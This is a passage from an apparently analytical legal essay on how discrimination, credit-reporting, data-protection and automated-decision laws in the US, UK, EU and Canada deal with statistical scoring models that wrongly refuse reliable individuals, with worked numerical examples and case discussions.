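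Entropy is also an odd guide for a lender that can accept a risk of at most 9%. An applicant with a 10% risk is borderline, but the entropy is just 0.47, so the officer would never look more closely at the applicants whose results a closer look could most easily change.

Sargeant and colleagues think that neither method is direct discrimination under the UK's Equality Act, because entropy is not a close enough proxy for a protected ground. Indirect discrimination is more likely. Withholding predictions sends more minority applicants into a slower, less consistent process, and the firm would have to show that this reduces mistakes and that nothing less harmful would work. A warning is easier to defend because everyone goes through the same process and the officer loses no information. But if warnings lead officers to refuse minority applicants whom the model would have accepted, they may be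 unlawful too.

One alternative they suggest is a different uncertainty threshold for each group. But a firm that chose the threshold by an applicant's race might be discriminating directly, which the law would not allow it to justify. They also recommend that officers record why they agreed or disagreed with the model. Nobody has yet shown that yellow flags lead to fewer wrong refusals.

### The 1991 ban on adjusting test scores

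In the 1980s, many American state employment offices gave job-seekers an aptitude test and ranked them within their own racial group. A Black applicant could therefore rank higher than a white applicant with the same score. In 1989 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences recommended continuing to adjust the scores. The committee reasoned that an imperfect test screens out able minority workers more often than equally able majority workers, so its false negative rate is higher for minority workers.

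Congress banned the practice two years later, in 1991. Title VII now forbids employers to adjust the scores of employment tests, use different cutoffs or otherwise alter the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The ban contains no exception for adjustments that make a test more accurate. If an employer's test worked like the SAT in Roth's example, the employer would have to use one cutoff for everyone and accept either 240 mistakes in total or 40 mistakes that all hurt the minority.

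Pauline Kim points out in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) that the ban may not cover a model that scores CVs, because reading a CV is arguably not a test. The ban does not apply to lending, although a federal credit regulation forbids lenders from considering race or sex. An employer or lender outside the ban can still face an ordinary claim of disparate treatment.

### *Ricci* and changing a model after seeing the results

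New Haven's fire department held exams in 2003 for promotion to lieutenant and captain. On the lieutenant exam, 25 of 43 white candidates passed, compared with six of 19 Black candidates, and all ten people eligible for immediate promotion were white. The city discarded the results of both exams because it feared a disparate impact claim if it used them. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued. In *Ricci v. DeStefano*, the Supreme Court ruled for them by five votes to four, holding that the city had treated them worse because of race. The city could have justified this only if it had "a strong basis in evidence" that using the results would have been illegal, and it did not.

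Some scholars conclude that once a company has seen that its model produces a racial disparity, it may not change the model for that reason. Hellman and Kim reject this reading. The firefighters had spent months and a good deal of money preparing for a test that the city had promised to use, but next month's loan applicants have not studied for the current model and have no right to be judged by it. The Court also said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to make it fair to people of every race.

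I find the narrower reading more convincing for changes that affect only future applicants. But the Court also objected that the city had acted because the successful candidates were white, and that objection doesn't depend on how long anyone had studied. A lender is therefore safest if it tests a model for unequal errors before using it and can justify each change by something other than the racial totals, such as an unreliable input.

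### Sex as an input in *Loomis*

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed the use of a protected trait to improve predictions. Eric Loomis had received a six-year prison sentence after the judge saw his COMPAS risk scores, which took his sex into account. He argued that using his sex this way violated his right to due process. The court disagreed, reasoning in a passage Hellman quotes that "if the inclusion of gender promotes accuracy", it serves defendants as well as institutions.

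Adding sex to a risk model serves some defendants better than others. Suppose that, of people with a certain criminal record, 50% of the men and 30% of the women reoffend, and a court sees equal numbers of each. A model that doesn't use sex gives everyone in this group a 40% risk. If "high risk" starts at 35%, that model wrongly labels 70 of every 100 women as high risk, and adding sex removes the label from all the women. If "high risk" starts at 45%, nobody has the label until sex is added, so adding it helps no woman and leads the model to wrongly label 50 of every 100 men.

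Employers can't justify treating men and women differently by showing that it makes predictions more accurate, since the Court in *Manhart* did not accept an accurate average as a defence. If a Wisconsin prison used a similar score to choose its guards and marked men down for being men, a rejected man would have a strong claim even if this made the score more accurate. Loomis complained of an unfair procedure rather than unequal treatment, so the court did not have to decide whether accuracy justifies treating the sexes differently. The ruling also offers little guidance on the use of race, which American courts review more strictly than the use of sex.

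The court did require five written warnings with each COMPAS report, including one about studies that questioned how COMPAS treats minority offenders. Sargeant and colleagues compare these warnings to their yellow flag. They doubt that the warnings make judges more sceptical, because judges have limited ability to evaluate the tool and tend to be influenced by a score once they have seen it.

### Is a race-aware model unequal treatment?

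Hellman accepts that a public authority cannot lawfully use different thresholds for Black and white defendants. But she argues that the law may allow a model to use race to decide which other facts matter. In her example, unstable housing predicts reoffending for white defendants but not for Black defendants. A race-blind model would then overstate the risk of Black defendants with unstable housing. A model with two tracks could count housing only for white defendants.

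Hellman's argument relies on two cases in which courts accepted racial categories. A federal court allowed questions about race on the census because collecting information is not the same as using it to treat people differently. Another court allowed police to look for a Black man after a victim had described her attacker as Black. The police had relied on a generalisation about witnesses, not one about Black people. Hellman infers that a racial category is suspect only if it affects someone fairly directly and expresses a generalisation about a racial group. In her view, the use of race in the two-track model does neither, because race only determines how the model uses the housing data.

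Neither comparison fits very well. The census affects people years later, through other decisions, whereas the race entry in a risk model can change a defendant's score immediately. "Unstable housing means less for Black defendants" also sounds like a generalisation about Black defendants. The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power could have said, in the same way, that sex only determined how it interpreted an employee's age. Hellman cautions that the Supreme Court has not ruled on either situation and that the case law may have no consistent rationale.

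Kim looks at an earlier stage, when people build the model. Suppose a developer finds that supervisors underrated Black workers who were as productive as others, and drops those ratings from the training data. The developer considered race, but white applicants had no right to benefit from biased ratings. Kim treats choosing a better target and collecting more data about a minority the same way. At the other extreme, selecting a fixed share of each group is probably unlawful. Using race as an input falls in between, and she thinks it can be lawful if it improves accuracy and does not consistently favour one group.

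The obvious objection comes from *Bostock* (2020), where the Supreme Court's test for causation was to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". If changing an applicant's recorded race turns a refusal into a loan, race seems to have caused the refusal. Kim replies that the right comparison is with the model the developer would otherwise have built. There is no single such model, because different samples, methods and random steps would have produced different results for the same person. A white applicant can show at most that her chances changed, and some white applicants' chances may have improved.

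This argument works well for changes to the training data, since nobody can say who would have succeeded under the other model. It is weaker when the model uses race as an input, because an expert can then rerun it with only the applicant's race changed. Kleinberg and colleagues recommend the same experiment for detecting discrimination against minorities. A court that accepts this evidence from a Black applicant would find it hard to ignore from a white applicant.

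Other scholars assume that race-aware models do treat people unequally, and try to defend them as affirmative action. Jason Bent relies on the Title VII cases that let employers correct a clear imbalance in traditionally segregated jobs. Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang want public authorities to show that a model offsets their own past discrimination. Kim objects that few authorities could prove this, and that those few would hesitate to gather evidence against themselves.

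### The Harvard ruling

Their approach became riskier in 2023, when the Supreme Court ruled against the admissions systems of Harvard and the University of North Carolina in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*. Both universities had considered race as one factor among many. The Court reasoned that because places are limited, favoring some applicants because of race disadvantages others. It also held that universities may not stereotype applicants by assuming that people of one race think alike. They may still consider an applicant's own account of how race has affected her life.

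The ruling applies to public bodies and to institutions that receive federal money, not directly to a private lender or employer. But its reasoning counts against models that use race as an input. Loans and jobs are limited, as college places are, and a model that weighs housing data differently for Black people makes an assumption about each of them based on their group. Its developer could answer that the aim is an accurate prediction for everyone, whereas Harvard wanted a diverse class. The Court did not consider that argument, and a lower court might accept it.

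Changing the training data or the target is legally safer, because the finished model does not sort applicants by race. In 2024 the Supreme Court declined to hear a challenge to a selective Virginia high school that had replaced its entrance exam with race-neutral criteria, partly to admit a more diverse class. That left in place an appeals court ruling that upheld the new policy, though the refusal sets no precedent.

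### Positive action in the UK

UK law also protects majority applicants. A lender that accepts a 12% risk from Black applicants but not from white ones discriminates directly against the white ones, and a good motive is no defence. The main exception is positive action under section 158 of the Equality Act, which lets an organisation take proportionate steps to help people with a protected characteristic if it reasonably thinks they suffer a disadvantage connected to it, have different needs or participate less in an activity. In *R (Z) v Hackney London Borough Council* (2020), the Supreme Court allowed a charity to reserve its homes for Orthodox Jews, who faced particular difficulty finding housing.

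A lender could probably rely on section 158 to help minority applicants with thin credit files document their rent payments. A lower risk threshold for them would be harder to defend, because better information could reduce the same disadvantage without refusing anyone for being white.

For recruitment and promotion, section 159 is stricter. An employer may prefer a candidate from a disadvantaged or under-represented group only if she is as qualified as her rival, and it may not have a policy of always doing so. In *Furlong v Chief Constable of Cheshire Police* (2019), the force treated all 127 candidates who passed an interview as equally qualified, then favoured minority candidates among them. An employment tribunal did not believe that all 127 were equally qualified, and a white candidate won his claim. An employer that treats everyone above a model's threshold as equally qualified would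 run the same risk. Section 159 therefore does not let an employer add points to minority candidates' scores, even if it knows that its model underrates them.

### Using sensitive data to find bias in the EU

Before a lender can correct unequal errors between ethnic groups, it has to find them, but EU data protection law generally forbids it to process data on ethnicity. Article 10(5) of the EU's 2024 AI Act made an exception, but only for providers of high-risk systems, which include many models for hiring and credit. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* replaced that exception with a broader one in Article 4a. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

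Article 4a also covers providers of other AI systems and the organisations that use AI, so a bank can now check a model it bought. The processing must be strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and the bank must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must restrict access to the data, keep them from other parties, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. The EU's data protection authorities had asked for narrow limits of this kind in January 2026, as National Law Review reported.

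The deletion rule works for a bank that uses ethnicity to test and retrain a model, but not for a model that needs each new applicant's ethnicity to make a prediction. The article also removes only a data protection restriction. If the bank corrects for unequal errors by lowering the threshold for one ethnic group, a majority applicant who is refused could still claim direct discrimination.

For most organisations, checking is optional, because the broader permission in Article 4a creates no duty to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems have a separate duty to do so. British public authorities have less choice. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had broken the law by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether its face recognition software was biased, although nobody had proved that it was. A private bank in Britain has no such duty, and one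 that wants to check still has to ask its customers about their ethnicity. Customers who expect the answer to count against them may not give one.

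## Laws that address the error itself

Jeffrey Ewert, a prisoner in Canada, won a case about the accuracy of the prison service's predictions about him, although he could not show that they were wrong. Ewert is Métis, a member of one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, and is serving two life sentences for murder and attempted murder. The prison service had scored him with tools that estimate whether a person is a psychopath or will reoffend. The developers had tested these tools mostly on non-Indigenous people, and no research had confirmed that they worked for Indigenous people. The scores influenced decisions about his security level, escorted leave and parole.

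In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), all nine judges of the Supreme Court of Canada rejected Ewert's equality claim. His expert had testified that the prison service's risk-assessment tools were probably less accurate for Indigenous prisoners, but could not say whether the difference was tolerable or profound. Ewert therefore could not prove that the tools overestimated Indigenous prisoners' risk or led to harsher treatment. He lacked this proof partly because the prison service had never done the research.

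Seven of the judges still ruled for him under a prison statute that requires the service to "take all reasonable steps" to ensure that any information it uses about an offender is as accurate as possible. Ewert had to prove only that the service had not done enough to check whether the scores were accurate, not that they were wrong. The service had known about the concern since 2000. It had studied some other tools and stopped using them for Indigenous prisoners, but it had not checked the ones Ewert challenged. This failure breached the statute, even though the resulting lack of research had defeated his equality claim.

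The government argued that a statistical score cannot be accurate or inaccurate, because it only predicts well or badly. The majority answered that the service must then take steps to use scores that predict well. The two dissenting judges thought the statute was about record-keeping, so the service would comply by recording each prisoner's score correctly. Most laws on accuracy raise the same question of whether they cover only the facts in a person's file or also predictions based on those facts.

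Even the majority's reading helps only some of the people whom a tool misjudges. Suppose that 60% of non-Indigenous prisoners with a high score reoffend, but only 40% of Indigenous prisoners with that score do. If research revealed this difference, the service might have to adjust the tool or stop using it for Indigenous prisoners. But if the research found a rate of 60% in both groups, the tool would pass, and the 40% in each group who would not reoffend would keep their high scores. An Ontario Bar Association article written before the ruling says that such tools produce conclusions about "the flock of geese" and not about any individual goose.

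Ewert's remedy was also narrow. The Court declared that the service had broken the law, but it did not overturn any of the decisions about him. He would have to challenge those separately, 18 years after his first complaint.

In the example of the 100 applicants, the lender refused ten people who would have repaid. The facts in their files were correct, and their score of 60% was calibrated. Laws on accuracy, explanation and testing apply whether or not these people belong to a protected group, but most would not get them a loan.

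### Correcting the file

The US Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970 covers companies that compile reports on people for lenders, insurers, employers and landlords. These companies must follow reasonable procedures to assure "maximum possible accuracy". A lender that refuses someone because of a report must tell her which company supplied it, and she can then get a free copy. If she disputes an entry, the reporting company generally has 30 days to investigate and must correct or delete anything it finds wrong or cannot verify.

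This works well for mistaken identity. In 2011 a car dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car because his credit report said he might be on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. TransUnion, the credit bureau, had compared only first and last names. A jury found that it had violated the Fair Credit Reporting Act. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that 1,853 people could sue over the accuracy of their reports because TransUnion had sent the misleading reports to businesses, but excluded another 6,332 whose reports had stayed in TransUnion's files.

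TransUnion could have avoided many of these false positives by comparing dates of birth. But a lender can't look up whether someone will repay a loan, and federal appeals courts have tended to require that an inaccuracy be objectively verifiable. A miscalculated score can also lead to liability. In January 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ordered Equifax, another credit bureau, to pay $15 million, partly because faulty code had produced wrong credit scores. The ten reliable borrowers would have nothing to dispute, though, because the lender's model calculated their scores correctly from correct facts. American lenders must also tell applicants the main reasons for a refusal, which may help them improve their scores but doesn't show that it was a mistake.

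*Kistler v. Eightfold AI* tests whether the FCRA covers scores for job applicants. Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued the hiring-software company in January 2026. They allege that it gathers data from sources such as social media profiles and sells rankings of candidates without giving them a chance to correct mistakes (Bloomberg Government, *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026)). The software also allegedly labels people as a "team player" or an "introvert" before any human sees their application (Akin, *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026)). The complaint relies on the FCRA and two California statutes, not on discrimination law (Towards Justice, *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc*).

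Eightfold says it uses data that candidates intentionally share or its customers provide. In April it asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it sells software for employers' internal use and is not a reporting agency (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). The question was still open in October (Mills, *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, 2026).

The Act doesn't cover every score. In 2022, a court held that a risk score for retail customers was not a consumer report because it had no bearing on whether they could get credit (Inside Class Actions' *Court Grants in Part Dismissal of Certain Privacy Claims Including CCPA Claim* (2022)). Eightfold can't rely on quite the same argument, because the Act expressly covers reports for employment.

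If Kistler and Bhaumik win, applicants could find out, for example, that the software had mixed up their records with those of someone of the same name. They would not have to prove bias, and the Act provides $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation, as National Law Review points out. For 10,000 applicants, that would be $1 million to $10 million. Applicants whom the software scored accurately would get as much as those it scored wrongly. But an able candidate with an accurate CV and a low score would have no entry to correct, and it is hard to see how anyone could disprove a label such as "introvert".

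EU data protection law has a similar limit. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to keep personal data accurate and gives people a right to have errors corrected. Von Ungern-Sternberg (2022), in *Discriminatory AI and the Law*, considers predictions about people personal data, but thinks the right covers only mistakes that someone can verify, such as attributing data to the wrong person, and generally not the method behind a prediction. The EU's Court of Justice similarly said in *Nowak* (2017), a case about an accountancy exam, that candidates can demand a correction if the examiners mixed up two scripts, but can't use data protection law to correct their wrong answers.

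The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), a new law on automated decisions, will let people correct inaccurate personal data behind a decision, but not "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations".

### Explanations and human review

Someone whose file is correct may still be able to ask a human to reconsider a decision. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect people. A company may automate such a decision if a contract requires it, a law allows it or the person explicitly consents. It must then generally let the person put their case to a human and contest the decision.

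Credit bureaus argued that the rule on automated decisions did not apply to them because they only calculate scores, and lenders make the decisions. The Court of Justice disagreed in *SCHUFA* (2023), a case about Germany's main credit bureau. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In that case, a low score almost always led to a refusal. The Court reasoned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the bureau would have no duty to explain the score, and the lender often couldn't explain it. The Court did not say how much weight a lender must give a score to draw on it "strongly".

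In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer had a right to an explanation of how the credit company had actually used the personal data to reach its result. The credit company might meet this duty by saying how different data would have changed the outcome, but not by simply providing a complicated formula. If the company claims the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it has to show the information to a court or data protection authority, which then decides how much the customer can see.

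Under this ruling, the lender might tell a refused applicant that her risk would have been 25% instead of 60% if she had lived at her address for two more years. She could check whether the lender had the right address and dates. If it did, she could argue that she moved only to be closer to her job. The GDPR does not say how the lender must respond. An employee who checks only whether the model used the right facts will confirm the refusal, while one who asks whether this applicant would repay might look at her rent receipts and approve the loan.

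The UK has since loosened its version of Article 22. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 generally permits automated decisions that do not rely on sensitive data, provided people can get human intervention and contest the outcome.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which was due to apply from August 2026, also covers decisions where a human makes the final choice. A person can ask the organisation that used a high-risk system, for example in hiring or credit, to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but the article does not entitle her to a new decision.

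Colorado's law describes the reviewer's duties in more detail. From 1 January 2027, a company that turns someone down with significant help from an automated system must describe the system's role within 30 days and, on request, offer "meaningful human review". The reviewer must have the power to change the decision, consider relevant evidence and not "default to the system output". An officer who reads rent receipts and overrules the model would be doing what the law describes, and this could help the ten reliable borrowers even though their scores are calibrated.

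But a company has to offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". According to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), only the attorney general can enforce these rights, and until 2030 must generally give a company 60 days to fix a curable violation. The privacy group EPIC also objects that many industries are exempt. The law does not treat fraud prevention as a consequential decision, so an honest person flagged by a fraud model may get no review.

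The start date is not quite certain either. The law replaces a broader 2024 act, which Elon Musk's company xAI had challenged in court with the support of the US Justice Department. A judge suspended enforcement of that act in April 2026, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned that the lawsuit could delay the replacement too.

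California's privacy regulations on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027. They apply only to businesses that are larger or handle a lot of personal data, and only when a system makes a decision without meaningful human involvement. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that these businesses must let people either opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a human who can overturn it. An exception covers hiring and admissions systems that only assess ability, if they work for that purpose and do not unlawfully discriminate. An able candidate whom a valid test rejects may therefore be unable to opt out or appeal, although these rights would be most useful to such a candidate.

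Existing employees will get more protection. At the end of September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed limits on the use of AI to dismiss workers (Johnson, 2026, *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*). The bill on this subject, SB 947, forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system when they fire or discipline someone. They must check its output against other information, such as the person's work or a manager's evaluation. Mills gives its starting date as 1 July 2027. An employer can make this check because it has seen the worker's performance, but it has not seen how a rejected applicant would have performed.

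### Duties to test the model

Other laws require an organisation to find out how often its system is wrong, or at least to let people check its results. Houston's school district scored its teachers by comparing their pupils' improvement on tests with a statistical model's prediction, and it wanted to remove most of those with low scores. SAS, the company that ran the model, kept its method secret, so teachers could not verify their scores. The district would not promptly correct a mistake in one score, because recalculating it could change everyone else's.

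In 2017 a federal judge let the teachers take their procedural due process claim to trial. The US Constitution requires public bodies to follow a fair procedure before taking away certain interests, including some public jobs, and the judge thought that teachers who could not check their scores might lose their jobs by mistake. But he rejected a separate claim that the scores were too unreliable to use, because the Constitution lets governments use fairly imprecise methods. Later that year the district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers because of scores they could not verify.

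The teachers gained a chance to find errors in the calculation, but no right to a good model. If a teacher's pupils did badly because many of them had flu on the day of the test, the score might be calculated correctly and still be wrong about the teacher. Due process also binds only public bodies, so the lender's applicants could not use it, and it generally protects an existing job more than an application for one.

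British public authorities have a duty closer to the one in *Ewert*. The Equality Act requires them to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. In *Bridges* (2020), the judges found that South Wales Police had broken this duty by not checking their face recognition software for bias. The police had twice used it near Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, though it had not mistaken him for anyone. The manufacturer had refused to reveal its training data. The judges found this understandable but said it did not excuse the police from their own duty.

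The police had relied on figures from their own operations. Of 188 alerts about men, 124 were false (66%), compared with 84 of 102 alerts about women (82%). The Court pointed out that these figures could not be used to tell whether the software was biased, because the police had deleted the data on people who did not trigger an alert. If 10,000 men and 10,000 women had walked past the cameras, the false positive rates would have been about 1.2% for men and 0.8% for women. If only 5,000 women had walked past, the rate for women would have been about 1.7%.

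Bridges won a declaration that the police had broken the law. The duty to have "due regard" to equality is useful because a claimant doesn't need figures that only the authority could collect. But it only requires the authority to investigate and consider the results. It does not set a maximum error rate, and a person misidentified by well-tested software can't use it to claim compensation.

Consumer protection law can apply to private companies. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair practices, which cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. In December 2023 it brought a case against Rite Aid, the pharmacy chain whose system for identifying suspected shoplifters made more false matches in stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities. Because of false matches, employees had followed customers, called the police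 on them or searched them. An 11-year-old girl was among those searched.

The Commission alleged that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy, had used poor photographs and had not tracked false matches. One obvious warning sign was that, in a five-day period, the system reported the same person more than 900 times in over 130 stores across the country. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but agreed not to use face recognition for security for five years and to delete its photographs and the models built from them.

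The legal test did not depend on ethnicity, so it also covered white customers whom the system misidentified. This makes the law one of the better ones for dealing with errors themselves. The test weighs injury against benefit, so it could in principle also cover a lender that turns away 22 reliable people to save €800. The Commission would have a harder case against the lender, because refusing a risky borrower is a normal business decision, while a false match is easy to prove once someone checks the customer's identity. Individuals can't sue under this law, and the settlement paid the misidentified customers nothing.

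The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate enough for their purpose. Developers must state the level of accuracy in the instructions and, where appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups. These requirements were due to apply to hiring and credit systems from August 2026, but the amendment that widened the exception for sensitive data also postponed them to December 2027.

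Such a requirement could expose a poor model or one that works badly for a minority, but it would do little for the ten reliable borrowers. The lender's model is right about 85 of the 100 applicants, and its developer could truthfully report that figure while the lender kept refusing the same ten people.

### Proposals for an individual right

In 2019, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed a "right to reasonable inferences" for predictions that are hard to verify but lead to important decisions, or that threaten people's privacy or reputation. Before using such a prediction, a company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why it is relevant to the decision, and whether the data and methods are reliable. People could later challenge unreasonable predictions about them.

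This would probably stop a lender from using web traffic that doesn't help predict repayment. The firm that refuses everyone in the late-paying postcode is a harder case, because its 80% figure is reliable and relevant. A regulator could still decide that judging people by their neighbours is unacceptable and ban that type of data. The ban would help the 200 punctual residents, but it wouldn't identify who pays on time. If the firm switched to payment histories, it would probably make fewer mistakes, but the predictions behind the remaining ones would count as reasonable.

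Von Ungern-Sternberg argues that discrimination law already contains such a right. An organisation that has to justify a disadvantage must show that its method meets certain standards, which lawyers and computer scientists still have to work out. This is a plausible reading of the justification stage, but Alice and the lender's six reliable majority applicants would not reach that stage, because they can't show a disadvantage connected with a protected ground.

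In *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022), Sarah Cen and Manish Raghavan argue that a decision-maker should not assume that a rule fits someone like Alice just because it works well on average. Before harming her, the decision-maker should consider whether she might be an exception. How much care it must take depends on how serious the harm would be, how well the rule accounts for her circumstances and how uncertain the prediction remains.

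Of the three proposals, Cen and Raghavan's comes closest to addressing the problem of a statistic that is correct for a group but wrong about one person. Alice's electricity company knows that she has been a customer for twelve years but ignores this, so it has not considered her circumstances well. Its prediction is also weak grounds for a large deposit, since 95% of the group will pay. The proposal would require the company to look at her payment record or give a good reason for not doing so.

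It is less clear what the approach would do for the lender's applicants. The lender can't tell which ten of the 25 it refused would repay. It could ask for more information, but if that didn't identify the ten, it would have to lend to all 25 or refuse all 25. Cen and Raghavan propose a right to serious consideration and do not claim that everyone must get the benefit of the doubt. A lender could give an applicant that consideration and still be wrong about whether they would repay.

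Zuiderveen Borgesius prefers new rules for each sector to one general right, and suggests asking which rules a sector already has and why, what risks AI creates there, and whether the existing rules still achieve their purpose. The answers would differ considerably between sectors. A law on benefits could forbid an agency from stopping payments until an investigator has found actual evidence of fraud. A law on credit could require lenders to consider rent receipts from people with little credit history.

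This approach lets lawmakers decide how many mistakes of each kind are tolerable in a particular setting, which neither of the general rights does. But covering every sector would take a long time, and companies would dispute which sector they belong to, as Eightfold is now disputing whether credit reporting law applies to it.

### Cost, privacy and who complains

Businesses object that individual review is expensive. The US Chamber of Commerce wants Colorado to wait at least twelve months after publishing its final rules, or to introduce the duties in stages. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the Chamber in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, complains that the state has not estimated the cost to businesses. The attorney general has promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, but the Chamber replies that the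 promise is not binding. The Chamber represents the companies that would have to pay, but its complaint about the missing estimate is fair.

A lender might resist review because it could lose money even if every decision were correct. Suppose the lender reviews the 25 refused applicants at €50 each, earns €100 on a good loan and loses €1,000 on a default. If the loan officer approved the ten reliable applicants and nobody else, the review would bring in €1,000 and cost €1,250. Approving one applicant who then defaulted would increase the loss from €250 to €1,250. The lender could therefore argue that review is not "commercially reasonable" in exactly the cases where it would correct mistakes. This calculation again leaves out the borrowers' gains, which would total €1,500 if each of the ten gained €150.

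Review can also reduce applicants' privacy. To show that she is an exception, a borrower may have to hand over bank statements, medical records that explain a missed payment, or details of a divorce. She can refuse, but if most reliable applicants provide the documents, the lender may start to treat a refusal as a bad sign. The right to supply more information can then become almost an obligation. The law could limit this by restricting which documents a lender may ask for and requiring the lender to delete them after the review, although the reviewer would then have less evidence to consider.

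Finally, people differ in their ability to use these rights. In a study published in 2013, the Federal Trade Commission had about 1,000 consumers check their credit reports with expert help. Roughly one in five got an error corrected, and one in 20 moved into a better credit tier. That is a good result for a law about factual errors, but most people don't have an expert to help them. Pa Edrissa Manjang, the Uber Eats courier, had support from a regulator and a union, and Ewert spent almost two decades on his case.

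Appeals can even widen the gap between groups while reducing the total number of mistakes. The lender wrongly refused four of 18 reliable minority applicants and six of 62 reliable majority applicants. Suppose one of the four minority applicants and three of the six majority applicants appeal, and all of them succeed. The false positive rate would fall from 22% to 17% for the minority and from 10% to 5% for the majority. A reliable minority applicant would then be 3.4 times as likely to be refused as a reliable majority applicant, up from 2.3 times. The lender could avoid this by reviewing all 25 refusals without waiting for complaints, but it would have to pay for every review.
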